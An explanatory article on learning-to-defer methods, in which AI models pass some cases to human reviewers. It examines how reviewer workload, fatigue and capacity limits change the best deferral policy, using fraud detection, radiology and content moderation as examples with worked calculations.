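# How workload, fatigue and limited capacity affect human accuracy when AI systems defer cases to people

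## What deferral systems assume about human reviewers

In a deferral system, a machine-learning model decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. Social media companies moderate posts in roughly this way, with software removing plainly forbidden material and human moderators screening the rest. Banks do something similar to detect fraud, and researchers have proposed the same arrangement for medical scans. Deferral is attractive because people and models tend to err on different cases, so a good division of labour can be more accurate than either working alone.

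To divide cases well between an AI system and a person, a designer needs some idea of how accurate the person is. Most methods treat that accuracy as fixed, which implies that an analyst with 300 alerts to clear by the end of the afternoon is as likely to be right about any one of them as an analyst with 80. If this is wrong, the number of cases a system defers, and which ones, will affect how well people decide them, and a sensible deferral policy would have to allow for that.

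### Two queues

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) simulates a bank's fraud team. An alert model scores every application to open an account, and analysts accept or reject the suspicious ones. The simulation uses a public dataset of one million synthetic applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. In the paper's central setting, refusing an honest applicant is weighted 0.057 times as heavily as accepting a fraudulent one, so one missed fraud counts about as much as 17 or 18 wrongly refused customers.

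The other example is a radiologist reading scans. A model reads each scan first, decides the ones it can, and leaves the rest to her. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, imagine her on a shift of more than ten hours, becoming less accurate over the morning and perhaps recovering for a while after lunch.

The analyst and the radiologist are both reviewers, the people who decide deferred cases. The deferral rule (technical papers call it the rejector) is the part of the system that chooses between model and reviewer. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides without a reviewer. If the bank has 1,000 alerts in a day and the rule sends 200 to analysts, coverage is 80%. The analysts' workload also depends on the number of alerts. On a day with 3,000 alerts, 80% coverage leaves them with 600.

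### The standard loss and its optimal rule

Rejection learning, the oldest form of deferral, doesn't take the reviewer's accuracy into account. It goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. The model may decline to answer but incurs a constant penalty each time, so it abstains whenever its confidence is too low, no matter who reviews the case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the constant penalty with the loss the human decision-maker would incur, and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. Rejection learning would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Rejection learning is equivalent to learning to defer when the decision-maker has the same loss on every case.

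The formulation that later papers treat as standard comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, who had content moderation and the triage of chest X-rays in mind. Let x be the information the model has about a case, y the correct answer, h(x) the model's answer and m the reviewer's. The deferral rule r(x) equals 0 if the model decides and 1 if the reviewer does. The loss is the expected share of wrong decisions:

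$$L(h,r)=P\big(r(x)=0\text{ and }h(x)\neq y\big)+P\big(r(x)=1\text{ and }m\neq y\big)$$

The first term is the chance that the model keeps a case and gets it wrong, and the second is the chance that the case goes to the reviewer and she gets it wrong.

Finding the best rule is then easy, at least on paper. The loss is an average over cases, and nothing in one case's term depends on the decision about any other case, so one can minimise it a case at a time. If the model decides, it does best to give the most probable answer. The optimal rule compares its chance of being right with the reviewer's, and defers when

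$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_{y'}P(y=y'\mid x)$$

The rule defers a case when the reviewer's chance of being right on it is at least the model's. If the model is 70% sure that an alert is fraudulent, and analysts get 80% of such alerts right, the alert goes to an analyst. The rule changes little when some errors cost more than others. Mozannar and Sontag also give a general loss in which the cost of a reviewer's decision can depend on the case, the true answer and the reviewer's answer. A bank can assign a higher cost to missed fraud, or add the cost of the analyst's time, and then compare expected costs instead of chances of error.

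The left-hand side of that inequality, the reviewer's chance of being right, can vary from case to case, which was the advance over rejection learning. But it depends only on the case, not on load (the number of cases given to one reviewer in a set period), the time of day or the other cases deferred. Madras and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the human decision-maker as "a fixed, unknown black-box". *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) is one of a few recent attempts to drop the assumption, and it criticises most methods for treating experts as "static oracles".

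A deferral rule can account for the time of day more easily than for workload. It can let the reviewer's chance of being right vary with the time, as Mou and colleagues do, and otherwise stay the same. Workload is harder to include because whether an analyst is rushed on one alert depends on how many other alerts the same rule has sent her. The cases can then no longer be decided independently, and choosing the better decision-maker for each one may not give the best overall result.

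Designers also treat a reviewer's accuracy as fixed when they estimate it from her past decisions, which she made under the workload that was normal at the time. If a new deferral rule doubles or halves her queue, that estimate may no longer be right. The assumption doesn't matter if her workload stays constant, or stays within a range where accuracy hardly changes.

### Rushing, fatigue, capacity and queue composition

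A complaint of overload can mean several things, which call for different remedies. The simplest is too many cases per hour. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) measure load as the number of tasks an operator receives in a fixed period. They expect her observations to get noisier as load rises, because she has less time or attention for each task. This rushing should stop soon after the queue shortens.

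Fatigue comes from too many hours or too much accumulated work, and recovering from it takes rest. Its cause matters a good deal for deferral. Zhang and colleagues assume that fatigue grows with the number of cases the reviewer has decided, so each case the model takes leaves her slightly less tired. In Mou and colleagues' simulation, the experts' accuracy depends only on the time step, regardless of who decided the earlier cases. Deferring less reduces a decline caused by workload but has no effect on one that depends only on time. In that case, a deferral rule can at most send the reviewer fewer cases when her accuracy is low and more when it is high.

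Reviewers can run out of capacity without becoming less accurate. An analyst may judge the hundredth alert of the day as well as the first but never reach the next one. Alves and colleagues express this limit as a whole number of cases for each analyst in each batch, and note that balancing work over a month is not the same as balancing it daily. The case-by-case rule ignores such limits, so it sends every alert to one analyst if she is better than the model and all her colleagues on each of them. Optimisation methods can add the limit as a constraint or, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), model the queue for scarce experts directly.

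Another factor is queue composition, which covers how hard the cases are, how many are positive, and what order they come in. A radiologist can find a day with sixty scans easier than one with forty, which is presumably why *Radiologist burnout* treats workload as the product of the number, size and complexity of examinations per unit of time. Designers can change the composition of a queue by changing how many cases the alert model flags. In the fraud data of Alves and colleagues, 1.1% of all applications are fraudulent, but among alerts the share is about 11% when the model flags 5% of honest applications, and below 6% when it flags 15% of them. The standard rule allows for the difficulty of each case but leaves out any effect of one case on the judgement of another, for instance if a long run of honest applications makes an analyst slower to suspect the next.

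These factors occur together in real work. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found that one hospital's correction rate for emergency reports was slightly lower at night than by day, though the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out an effect of fatigue, because the night shifts also had a lower load (20.22 reports an hour against 26.12) and the hospital required long rests before and after them. The slower pace may have masked some fatigue, or there may have been little fatigue in the first place.

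### Two ways for a reviewer to get worse

So far we have treated accuracy as a single number, which is misleading when positives are rare. An analyst who accepted every application in the fraud dataset would be right 98.9% of the time and catch no fraud. It is more informative to report both sensitivity, the share of actual positives that the reviewer catches, and specificity, the share of actual negatives that the reviewer clears.

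Either can change without the reviewer getting any worse at telling the two groups apart. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) includes a short primer on signal detection theory, which treats each case as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence. Positives give more on average than negatives, but the two distributions overlap. She says "positive" when the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′, which measures how well she discriminates. (Psychologists also call d′ "sensitivity", a term that can also mean the share of positives caught.) She can miss more positives because the distributions have moved closer together, which also raises false alarms, or because she has raised her threshold, which lowers them.

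An invented example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose 200 alerts include 22 frauds, about the 11% found above. A fresh analyst has a d′ of 2 and sets her threshold halfway between the two averages. Later in the day, either she raises the threshold by half a standard deviation, or her d′ drops to 1 and the threshold stays halfway. The last column uses the cost ratio of 0.057.

| Analyst | Frauds caught (of 22) | Honest applicants refused (of 178) | Decisions correct | Total cost, in missed frauds |
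|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 18.5 | 28 | 84% | 5.1 |
| Stricter threshold | 15.2 | 12 | 91% | 7.5 |
| Poorer discrimination | 15.2 | 55 | 69% | 9.9 |

Sensitivity falls from 84% to 69% either way. By the standard loss, however, the analyst with the stricter threshold has improved, because most applicants are honest and she now refuses fewer of them. She has become worse once the loss accounts for the cost of missed fraud. A system that tracked only her share of correct decisions would therefore send her more alerts. Kaza and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the true-positive and false-positive rates each depend on load.

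In real people, a stricter threshold is hard to tell apart from lost discrimination. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of experiments on people watching for rare signals, and researchers still dispute how much each contributes to the fall in detections. When false alarms start near zero, they can't fall much further, so a stricter threshold can look like lost discrimination. Lapsed attention is a third possible cause, since a person who stops attending for a while also misses signals and raises no false alarms. A study that reports only missed findings therefore can't distinguish between these causes.

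### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A load curve gives human accuracy as a function of load. Researchers can derive the best policy for a given load curve mathematically, but they cannot derive the curve itself from theory. Kaza and colleagues proved which tasks a system should refer once the curve is known, then had to estimate the curve from volunteers classifying targets on a simulated radar screen.

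Researchers can simulate systems that are too complicated to solve on paper, but they still choose how the simulated people tire. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, reviewers warm up and then decline along a programmed curve. Only deferred cases tire them, and they do not recover until the next session. A policy that does well in this simulation can exploit that form of decline if it exists, but the simulation does not show whether radiologists decline this way.

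In laboratory experiments, the researcher sets the load or the time on task and can trace a change in accuracy to it. But more control can make the task less like real work, a tension that Klein and Feltmate say runs through the history of vigilance research. *Fatigue in radiology* reports that performance on experimental tasks has not consistently matched performance in the clinic.

Hospital and business records, which sometimes cover millions of real cases with real stakes, can show how errors vary with workload and time of day under working conditions. But nobody assigned the workload at random. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of seven radiologists reading colon scans, found an effect of a scan's position in the sequence. Its authors concede that urgent scans may have come earlier, so the effect could reflect the type of case instead, although it was consistent at two centres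 with different workflows.

Randomised field trials best match the decision a hospital or bank has to make, because they compare whole ways of working on real cases. But a new way of working can change several things at once. A model that takes half the scans off a radiologist's list lowers her workload, changes the mix of the remaining scans and perhaps shortens her day. Researchers can measure whether she then finds more or fewer cancers, but they cannot tell which change was responsible unless they varied each one separately.

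## Theory: how many cases to defer when accuracy falls with load

If a reviewer's accuracy is fixed, deciding which cases to defer largely settles how many to defer. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) considers a model that judges each day whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon, and an expert who can check some of its answers. The expected saving from checking a day's answer is the expected reduction in the cost of errors minus the cost of the check. If the expert can check at most k days, the best policy picks the k days with the largest savings, leaving out any with negative savings. Raising k can add days but never removes any, each added day saves no more than the one before, and the total cost never rises. The proof is short because deferring one case changes the cost "independently of which other cases are deferred".

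When accuracy falls with load, the decision to defer one case is no longer independent of the decisions about the others. The designer has to choose a whole set of cases at once, and a batch of 100 has about 10³⁰ possible sets. In the simplest models of load, however, the designer can ignore nearly all of them.

### The referral index

In *Mixed-Initiative Nested Classification by Optimal Thresholding*, Hyun, Faied and colleagues present an early model of this kind, where an automated classifier passes the cases it marks "unknown" to a second classifier whose performance depends on workload. Kaza and colleagues start instead from a batch of K cases that arrive together. The AI model computes the probability p that each case is positive, decides some cases itself and defers the other n to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches a share T(n) of the positives she receives and wrongly flags a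 share F(n) of the negatives. One would expect T to fall and F to rise as n grows.

Let a missed positive cost c_miss and a false alarm c_false, and let each deferral cost c_r for the reviewer's time. (Correct decisions cost nothing here, although the paper allows them a cost too.) The model's expected cost on a case is that of its better answer:

$$C_{\text{model}}(p)=\min\{\,p\,c_{\text{miss}},\ (1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}\}$$

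The reviewer's expected cost on the same case depends on how many cases she has:

$$C_{\text{human}}(p,n)=c_r+p\,(1-T(n))\,c_{\text{miss}}+(1-p)\,F(n)\,c_{\text{false}}$$

The referral index is the difference between them, that is, the saving from deferring this case when n cases are deferred in all:

$$R(p,n)=C_{\text{model}}(p)-C_{\text{human}}(p,n)$$

Kaza and colleagues prove that, for any fixed n, the cheapest policy defers the n cases with the highest indices. To see why, write D for the set of deferred cases. The total cost of the batch is

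$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}C_{\text{model}}(p_k)-\sum_{k\in D}R(p_k,n)$$

The first sum is the cost of letting the model decide every case, so it doesn't depend on which cases are in D. If D includes one case and leaves out another with a higher index, swapping them lowers the total cost by the difference between their indices. The reviewer still has n cases after the swap, so T(n), F(n) and every index stay the same.

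A computer can then choose n by brute force. For each n from 0 to K, it calculates the indices at that load and adds up the n highest. It then picks the n with the largest sum. For 100 cases, this means ranking the batch at most 101 times.

The ranking has to be redone at each load because the order can change. Suppose a missed fraud costs 12 and a wrongly refused customer costs 8, and one alert has a 30% chance of fraud and another 55%. The model would accept the first customer and refuse the second, at an expected cost of 3.6 each. An analyst who catches 90% of frauds and refuses 20% of honest customers would save 2.12 on the 30% alert and 2.22 on the 55% alert (ignoring the cost of her time). Missing more frauds reduces her value most on the alerts that are likely to be fraud. If a longer queue lowers her catch rate to 70% and leaves her false alarms unchanged, the savings fall to 1.40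 and 0.90, and the 30% alert now comes first.

The method needs only the two curves T(n) and F(n), not a theory of how the reviewer thinks. But it assumes that she is equally good at all positives, including those that are hard for the model, and that she ignores why a case has reached her. A blurred scan may be hard for both the model and the radiologist, and the average curves will then overstate her accuracy on the scans the model is most likely to defer. An analyst who notices that her queue has a much higher share of fraud than applications in general may well start refusing more of them.

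### What the simulation compared

Kaza and colleagues simulated 25 versions of the problem, with costs and noise levels drawn at random, and ran 2,000 batches of 20 cases through each. One case in five was positive. With very few cases, the simulated operator distinguished positive from negative cases better than the model did (a d′ of roughly 2 to 3, against 1.5 to 2). Her d′ fell linearly as her load grew and would reach zero if she received the whole batch.

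In every version, the optimal policy's cost was at least 15% lower than that of a policy that deferred cases at random. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan's earlier *Decision Referrals in Human-Automation Teams* had reported a reduction of about 17%. Neither figure measures the benefit of taking load into account, because no policy in the comparison treated the operator's accuracy as fixed. The random policy also used the operator's load curve to decide how many cases to defer, and it did worse mainly because it ignored which cases were difficult for the model.

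Another policy deferred the same number of cases from every batch but picked them by index. When that number was well chosen, the policy did almost as well as the optimal one. One reason is that the optimal number didn't vary much between batches, and Kaza and colleagues expect a larger gap where it varies more. They also suggest that a constant load may have an advantage their simulation leaves out, since swings in workload can themselves cause stress and fatigue.

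### A worked example

A hypothetical batch of 100 alerts shows what a designer loses by ignoring load. The alerts are ranked from lowest to highest model confidence, and the model's chance of being right on the i-th alert is 0.5 + 0.005i, which rises from 50.5% on the first to 100% on the last. When the system defers n alerts to an analyst, her accuracy on each is 0.95 − 0.002n, so every additional alert lowers her accuracy on all of them by 0.2 percentage points. The example treats all errors as equally bad and does not count the analyst's time.

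Because she is equally good on every alert at any given load, the alerts on which the model is weakest have the highest indices. The system should defer from the top of the list, which leaves only the question of how many alerts to defer. The earlier paper by Kaza and colleagues derives a similar rule for a reviewer who weighs the evidence ideally. If positives and negatives are equally common and errors on either are equally serious, the rule is to defer the cases whose probability of being positive is nearest one half.

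| Policy | Alerts deferred | Analyst's accuracy | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 0 | – | 75.3 |
| Best number | 50 | 85.0% | 86.4 |
| Defer until analyst and model are equally accurate | 64 | 82.2% | 85.5 |
| Trust the analyst's fresh accuracy | 90 | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Analyst decides everything | 100 | 75.0% | 75.0 |

Suppose a designer measures the analyst's accuracy on a quiet day, finds that it is 95%, and applies the standard rule. The system then defers the first 90 alerts, because the model is no better than 95% on them. The designer expects about 95 correct decisions but gets 79, because an analyst with 90 alerts is right on only 77% of them.

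A more careful designer allows for the decline and stops when the analyst, at her actual load, is no better than the model on the next alert. That happens after 64 alerts, where her accuracy is 82.2% and the model's is 82%. Comparing the two at the true load looks like the obvious repair to the standard rule, but it still defers too many. The expected number of correct decisions is

$$n(0.95-0.002n)+\sum_{i=n+1}^{100}(0.5+0.005i)=75.25+0.4475n-0.0045n^2$$

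which is highest at n = 0.4475/0.009, or about 49.7. Checking the whole numbers on either side gives 50.

The reason is that each extra alert also lowers the analyst's accuracy on all the others. With 50 alerts, the analyst is right 85% of the time, while the model would be right 75% of the time on the 50th, so deferring that alert adds 0.10 correct decisions on average. It also lowers her accuracy by 0.002 on each of the other 49 alerts, a total loss of 0.098, so the net gain is 0.002. Deferring the 51st would gain 0.093 and lose 0.100, so the model should keep it, even though the analyst would be more than nine percentage points more accurate on it. By the 64th, the direct gain has shrunk to 0.002 and the loss has grown to 0.126.

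The same condition holds for any load curve. Write A(n) for the reviewer's accuracy with n cases and q_n for the model's accuracy on the n-th case in the ranking. Deferring the n-th case helps only if

$$A(n)-q_n\;>\;(n-1)\,\big[A(n-1)-A(n)\big]$$

The left side is the reviewer's advantage over the AI on the new case, and the right side is the accuracy she loses on her other cases. If her accuracy doesn't change with load, the right side is zero and the condition reduces to the standard rule.

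The bank won't find the optimum by retraining on fresh data. Suppose it starts by deferring 90 alerts, measures the analyst's accuracy at that load (77%), and reapplies the standard rule with that figure, which tells it to defer 54. Her accuracy rises to 84.2%, so at the next revision the bank defers 68, then 62, 65 and finally 64, where it stays. Each measurement is correct, but only for the current load. The best number to defer depends on how her accuracy would change at a different load, which the bank could learn only by varying the load.

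Comparing the system with the model alone would not reveal the problem either. Yu and colleagues show that deferring a given set of cases raises accuracy whenever the reviewer is more accurate on that set than the model. With 90 alerts deferred, the analyst is 77% accurate and the model averages about 73% on the same alerts, so the system does better than the model alone. Deferring any number from 1 to 99 gives higher accuracy than letting the model decide everything.

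The designer doesn't need to know the load curve very precisely. Deferring anywhere between 40 and 60 alerts gets within half a correct decision of the best result. A designer who believed that each deferred alert lowered the analyst's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points would defer 64, and one who believed it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points would defer 41. Both would lose less than one correct decision in 100, while a designer who assumed no decline would lose more than seven. With a more abrupt curve, such as one that is flat up to 50 cases and then collapses, a small error about where the drop begins could lose many more correct decisions.

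### Rushing and fatigue

In the example, a long queue lowers the analyst's accuracy on every alert, including the first, as happens with rushing. Fatigue lowers her accuracy only on later alerts. Suppose she takes as long as she likes, and her accuracy on the j-th alert of the day is 0.95 − 0.002j, however many follow it. Adding an alert to the end of her queue then doesn't reduce her accuracy on the others. The system should therefore keep deferring until she and the model are equally accurate on the last alert, a rule that defers too many alerts under rushing. Here it defers 64 alerts, and the system gets about 89.5 decisions right.

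The choice is less simple when alerts arrive through the day, because deferring one at nine in the morning pushes every later deferred alert down a place. If k more deferred alerts are still to come, this reduces later accuracy by a total of 0.002k. Subtracting that from her accuracy at nine leaves 82.2%, which is the accuracy she will have on her 64th and last alert, and the result is the same at any other hour. The system should therefore defer alerts whenever the model's confidence is below about 82%, all day long. A rule based only on her current accuracy would start the morning with a cut-off near 95% and use her freshest hours on alerts that the model could have handled. In this example, with the alerts in random order, that rule would defer a little over 70 alerts and produce about 89 correct decisions overall, so it loses only around half a correct decision.

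Deferring more cases can do more harm if the resulting fatigue lasts. *Fatigue and task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification* (Seraj, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) extends the referral model to ten successive batches of 20 cases. The operator has four levels of fatigue, from rested to exhausted, and the probability of moving between them depends on how many cases she gets. A rested operator has a 20% chance of becoming one level more fatigued after a batch in which she decides five cases or fewer, and a 60% chance after six to ten. With a light load she may recover from the two middle levels, but exhaustion is permanent. Her accuracy depends on both her fatigue and her current load, so the model also accounts for rushing.

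Fatigue here depends on how many cases she decides and not on which ones, so within each batch it is still best to defer those with the highest indices. Choosing the number is harder. Let V_t(f) be the lowest expected cost from batch t onwards when her fatigue is f. Then

$$V_t(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{n}\big\{c_t(f,n)+\mathbb{E}\,[V_{t+1}(f')\mid f,n]\big\}\Big]$$

where c_t(f,n) is the cost of the current batch with its n best cases deferred, and f′ is her fatigue afterwards. The second term is the price of tiring her. Seraj and colleagues calculate V backwards from the last batch, using 1,000 randomly generated batches to estimate the average at each step. (Zhang and colleagues treat a similar problem by reinforcement learning.)

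Seraj and colleagues compared this policy with the single-batch rule, which used the operator's current level of fatigue but did not account for later batches. The two performed about equally over a few batches, but this policy's advantage grew as the session went on. In a sample run that began with a rested operator, she became exhausted under the single-batch rule but not under the other policy, which sent her fewer cases. Most of the improvement came from fewer human errors, though the model made slightly more. The advantage remained when they changed the probabilities of moving between fatigue levels by up to five percentage points.

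These results don't establish how large the advantage would be for a real reviewer. The modeled operator can never recover from exhaustion, which makes planning ahead look especially valuable. The assumed effect of load is also severe, with a rested operator who receives ten cases catching only 57% of the positives. The probabilities of tiring are invented, and it is odd that an operator one level below exhaustion is more likely to reach it after six to ten cases (60%) than after 11 to 15 (20%).

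### Load-driven and clock-driven decline

Rushing and fatigue from accumulated cases are both load-driven: they ease when the system defers less. A clock-driven decline comes with the hour whatever the system defers. For that case Mou and colleagues derive the best rule, which is the standard one with a subscript t for the time:

$$P_t(m_t=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_{y'}P(y=y'\mid x)$$

There is no extra term for the harm that one deferral does to others, because it does none.

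Accuracy that falls with time and accuracy that falls with the number of cases handled can look identical in a hospital's or bank's records, but they call for different deferral policies. Suppose an analyst's accuracy falls from 95% at the start of her shift to 82% at the end. If time alone causes the decline, the system should start the morning by deferring every case the model is less than 95% sure of, then gradually lower the cut-off to 82%. If the number of cases she has handled causes it, as in the fatigue example, the cut-off should be about 82% from the start. A designer who mistakes load-driven fatigue for an effect of time will overuse her in the morning, and the opposite mistake will leave her idle for no benefit.

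Telling them apart requires checking whether her accuracy late in the day is higher on days when she decides fewer cases. An accuracy curve recorded under a single way of working can't show this. For example, some of Mou and colleagues' simulated experts follow the accuracy of real people who labelled every image in a session. If a model had taken half of those images, the annotators' accuracy might have fallen just as much by the end, about half as much, or hardly at all.

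### When some cases are more tiring than others

The referral index requires load to be a simple count of deferred cases, but those cases can differ in difficulty, as an older model shows. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) divides a fixed budget of human effort evenly among the cases that the algorithm doesn't take, so each remaining case receives more effort as the algorithm takes more. The human error rate can vary with both the case and the effort spent on it. For each share of cases automated, the method ranks cases by expected human error minus expected algorithmic error and gives the algorithm those with the largest differences. It then searches over the shares to find the best one. The ranking works because, once the share is fixed, the effort spent on one case doesn't depend on which others are deferred.

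They applied this to photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm alone about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them in the best way lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%. Effort in this experiment meant the number of doctors who graded a photograph, so part of the gain came from extra opinions on the difficult ones. The experiment doesn't show whether a single doctor becomes more accurate with fewer photographs and more time for each.

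Deciding what to defer becomes harder when cases add different amounts to the reviewer's workload. Suppose her accuracy on every case in her queue is 95% minus one percentage point for each minute of work in the queue. Case A takes 13 minutes, and the model has a 50% chance of getting it right. Cases B and C take five minutes each, and the model has a 60% chance of getting each one right.

| Cases deferred | Minutes of work | Reviewer's accuracy | Expected correct decisions (of 3) |
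|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 1.70 |
| A | 13 | 82% | 2.02 |
| B | 5 | 90% | 2.00 |
| A and B | 18 | 77% | 2.14 |
| B and C | 10 | 85% | 2.20 |
| A, B and C | 23 | 72% | 2.16 |

The best single case to defer is A, but the best two are B and C, with A left to the model. No single ranking can produce both answers. Ranking by the model's uncertainty puts A first at every load, so a search over loads would defer all three cases and miss the best set. The theorem's proof fails at the swap because replacing A with C keeps the number of cases the same but cuts the reviewer's work by eight minutes, which also changes her accuracy on B.

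Ranking by saving per minute would favour B and C here, but no such shortcut always works. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which the best way to fill a limited space may leave out the most valuable item because it is too bulky. A computer can solve it exactly for small batches and approximately for larger ones, if someone can estimate how demanding each case will be before the reviewer opens it. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may depend on how difficult the cases are, but their simulation does not include this effect.

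If the reviewer is tiring rather than rushed, the order of the cases also matters. Suppose her accuracy on a case is 95% minus one percentage point for each minute she has already worked. She can then expect 2.70 correct decisions if she takes B, C and then A. If she starts with A, she can expect only 2.54, because the 13 minutes she spends on it lower her accuracy on both B and C.

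## Theory: fixed review capacity and queues

A bank that doesn't know how its analysts' accuracy changes with workload can still limit how many alerts each analyst gets. Most deferral methods that account for workload similarly cap the number of cases or penalize use of the reviewer's time, and they treat her accuracy on each case as fixed.

### Capacity as a hard limit

Alves and colleagues built their fraud simulation to test DeCCaF, the "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework". DeCCaF first estimates each analyst's chance of being right on each alert. Earlier methods for teams generally needed every analyst's decision on every training case, which banks rarely have because normally only one analyst handles an alert. DeCCaF trains a single model on the whole team's past decisions, with the analyst's identity as an input, so the model can learn both what the analysts have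 in common and their individual strengths. A separate classifier estimates the chance that each application is fraudulent. In training, both models give more weight to cases where an error would be expensive.

The bank also supplies a table of how many alerts each analyst can review in each batch, such as a day's alerts. Training doesn't use the table, so the bank can change it on any morning when someone is ill or on leave.

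A solver then assigns the whole batch at once. It can accept an application automatically, reject it automatically or send it to one of the analysts, and it looks for the assignment that maximises

$$\sum_i\sum_a \hat P(\text{correct}\mid x_i,a)\,A_{i,a}$$

where A_{i,a} is 1 if alert i gets option a and 0 otherwise. Each alert gets exactly one option, and each analyst gets exactly the number of alerts in the table. (The printed formula has "arg min", but the text makes clear that the solver maximises.) Finding the best assignment can take very long for a large batch, so the solver returns the best one it has found by a time limit. Limits above 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

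Assigning alerts one at a time can use a good analyst on an alert that someone else would handle almost as well. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one of two alerts. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on the first and 90% on the second, and Ben has 90% and 60%. A rule that gives the first alert to the better analyst sends it to Ana and leaves Ben with the second, for 1.55 expected correct decisions. A solver that assigns both alerts together gives Ben the first and Ana the second, for 1.80.

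Alves and colleagues compared the methods in six scenarios, combining two alert rates with three cost ratios. Nine synthetic analysts and the classifier each took about a tenth of the alerts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. With the central cost ratio and the lower alert rate, its errors cost the equivalent of 3.4 missed frauds per 100 alerts, compared with 4.0 for random assignment and 3.6 for an older method that fills the analysts' quotas one alert at a time. DeCCaF was significantly better than the older method in five scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. In two scenarios, the estimates of which analyst would be right were no better than chance, so any gain there probably came from better choices about which alerts to leave to the classifier.

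This test could not have revealed an effect of workload. The formula that generates the analysts' errors uses the application's details and the alert model's score but has no term for load, so an analyst is as accurate on her last case as on her first. Every method that used the analysts also gave each of them the same number of alerts, so any fatigue in real analysts would have been the same under each method. Their training records came from a similar load, since the nine analysts had handled all the alerts in the past and handled nine-tenths of them in the test. DeCCaF would therefore suit a bank that kept its queues this steady, but not one that doubled an analyst's capacity in the table.

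Alves and colleagues also warn that the solver may send the hardest alerts to the strongest analyst, whose record will then look worse than it should. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen alerts, which would also provide fresh training data. If the bank also varied the queue length, it could use the same alerts to estimate a load curve.

The same group had already published *FiFAR* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2023), a larger test bed for methods of this kind. It contains decisions by 50 synthetic analysts on the same public dataset of bank account applications. Some of the analysts rely heavily on the model's score, some use only a few details of the application, and some are more likely to reject older customers wrongly. Researchers can vary the size of the batch, the fraction of it that goes to people, how evenly the analysts share the work and how many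 of them are absent. *FiFAR* uses 300 combinations of these settings. In one of them, the system defers a fifth of a batch of 250 applications, which is one case per analyst. As in the DeCCaF test, load has no effect on the synthetic analysts, whereas real ones might rush when they cover for absent colleagues.

### From a limit to a price

Some later papers give fatigue as a reason for limiting workload, but they still don't model its effect on accuracy. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), controlling workload is important because tired and overworked experts make mistakes. Its example is a method by Nguyen and colleagues (2025) that includes workload constraints in training.

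Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, also mention fatigue and burnout. In their model, a hospital fixes each decision-maker's long-run share of the cases, such as 90% for the model and 10% for a radiologist. They prove that the best policy has the form

$$\phi^*(x)=\arg\max_a\{\mu_a(x)-\lambda_a\}$$

Here μ_a(x) is decision-maker a's chance of being right on case x, and λ_a is a constant called a shadow price, which is roughly what one more place in a's queue is worth. If the radiologist can take only a tenth of the cases, she should get those on which her advantage over the model is largest. Subtracting the smallest advantage among those cases from her accuracy on every case picks out the same tenth. A capacity limit and a shadow price therefore describe the same policy, as long as the mix of cases stays the same.

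Such a price can make up for a missing load curve. In the last section's example of 100 alerts, the analyst's accuracy started at 95% and fell by 0.2 percentage points with each deferred alert, and the best policy deferred 50 alerts. A designer who assumes the analyst is always 95% accurate can get the same result with a cap of 50 or a price of 19.8 percentage points. With that price, the system defers only the alerts on which the model is no more than 75.2% sure. About half of the price corrects the designer's mistake, since the analyst is only 85% accurate with 50 alerts. The other 9.8 points account for the accuracy lost on the other 49 alerts when the 50th is deferred. Finding either the cap or the price still requires the load curve or trials at several loads.

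In Wu and colleagues' method, the hospital sets each decision-maker's share of cases in advance, and the system learns the penalties that enforce those shares. It keeps a counter for each decision-maker and multiplies it by a fixed number to get the penalty. If the radiologist's share is 10%, each case she gets adds 0.9 to her counter, and each case that goes to the model subtracts 0.1, down to a minimum of zero. With a multiplier of 0.05, two cases in a row raise her counter from zero to 1.8 and her penalty to nine percentage points. A smaller multiplier allows more accurate assignments in the long run, but lets her go further over her share before the penalty stops it. She could get the right number of cases over a month and still be overloaded on some afternoons.

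### Prices that rise with the backlog

When more cases arrive than reviewers can handle, the rest have to wait. In 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite these figures and propose a deferral rule for such a platform. For each post, the AI system estimates the expected loss from deciding alone, summed over the time people will view the post. It then estimates the loss from delaying other posts, using the number of similar posts already in the queue. The system sends the post to a reviewer if the first amount, suitably weighted, is larger, so a post needs a higher expected loss to join a longer queue.

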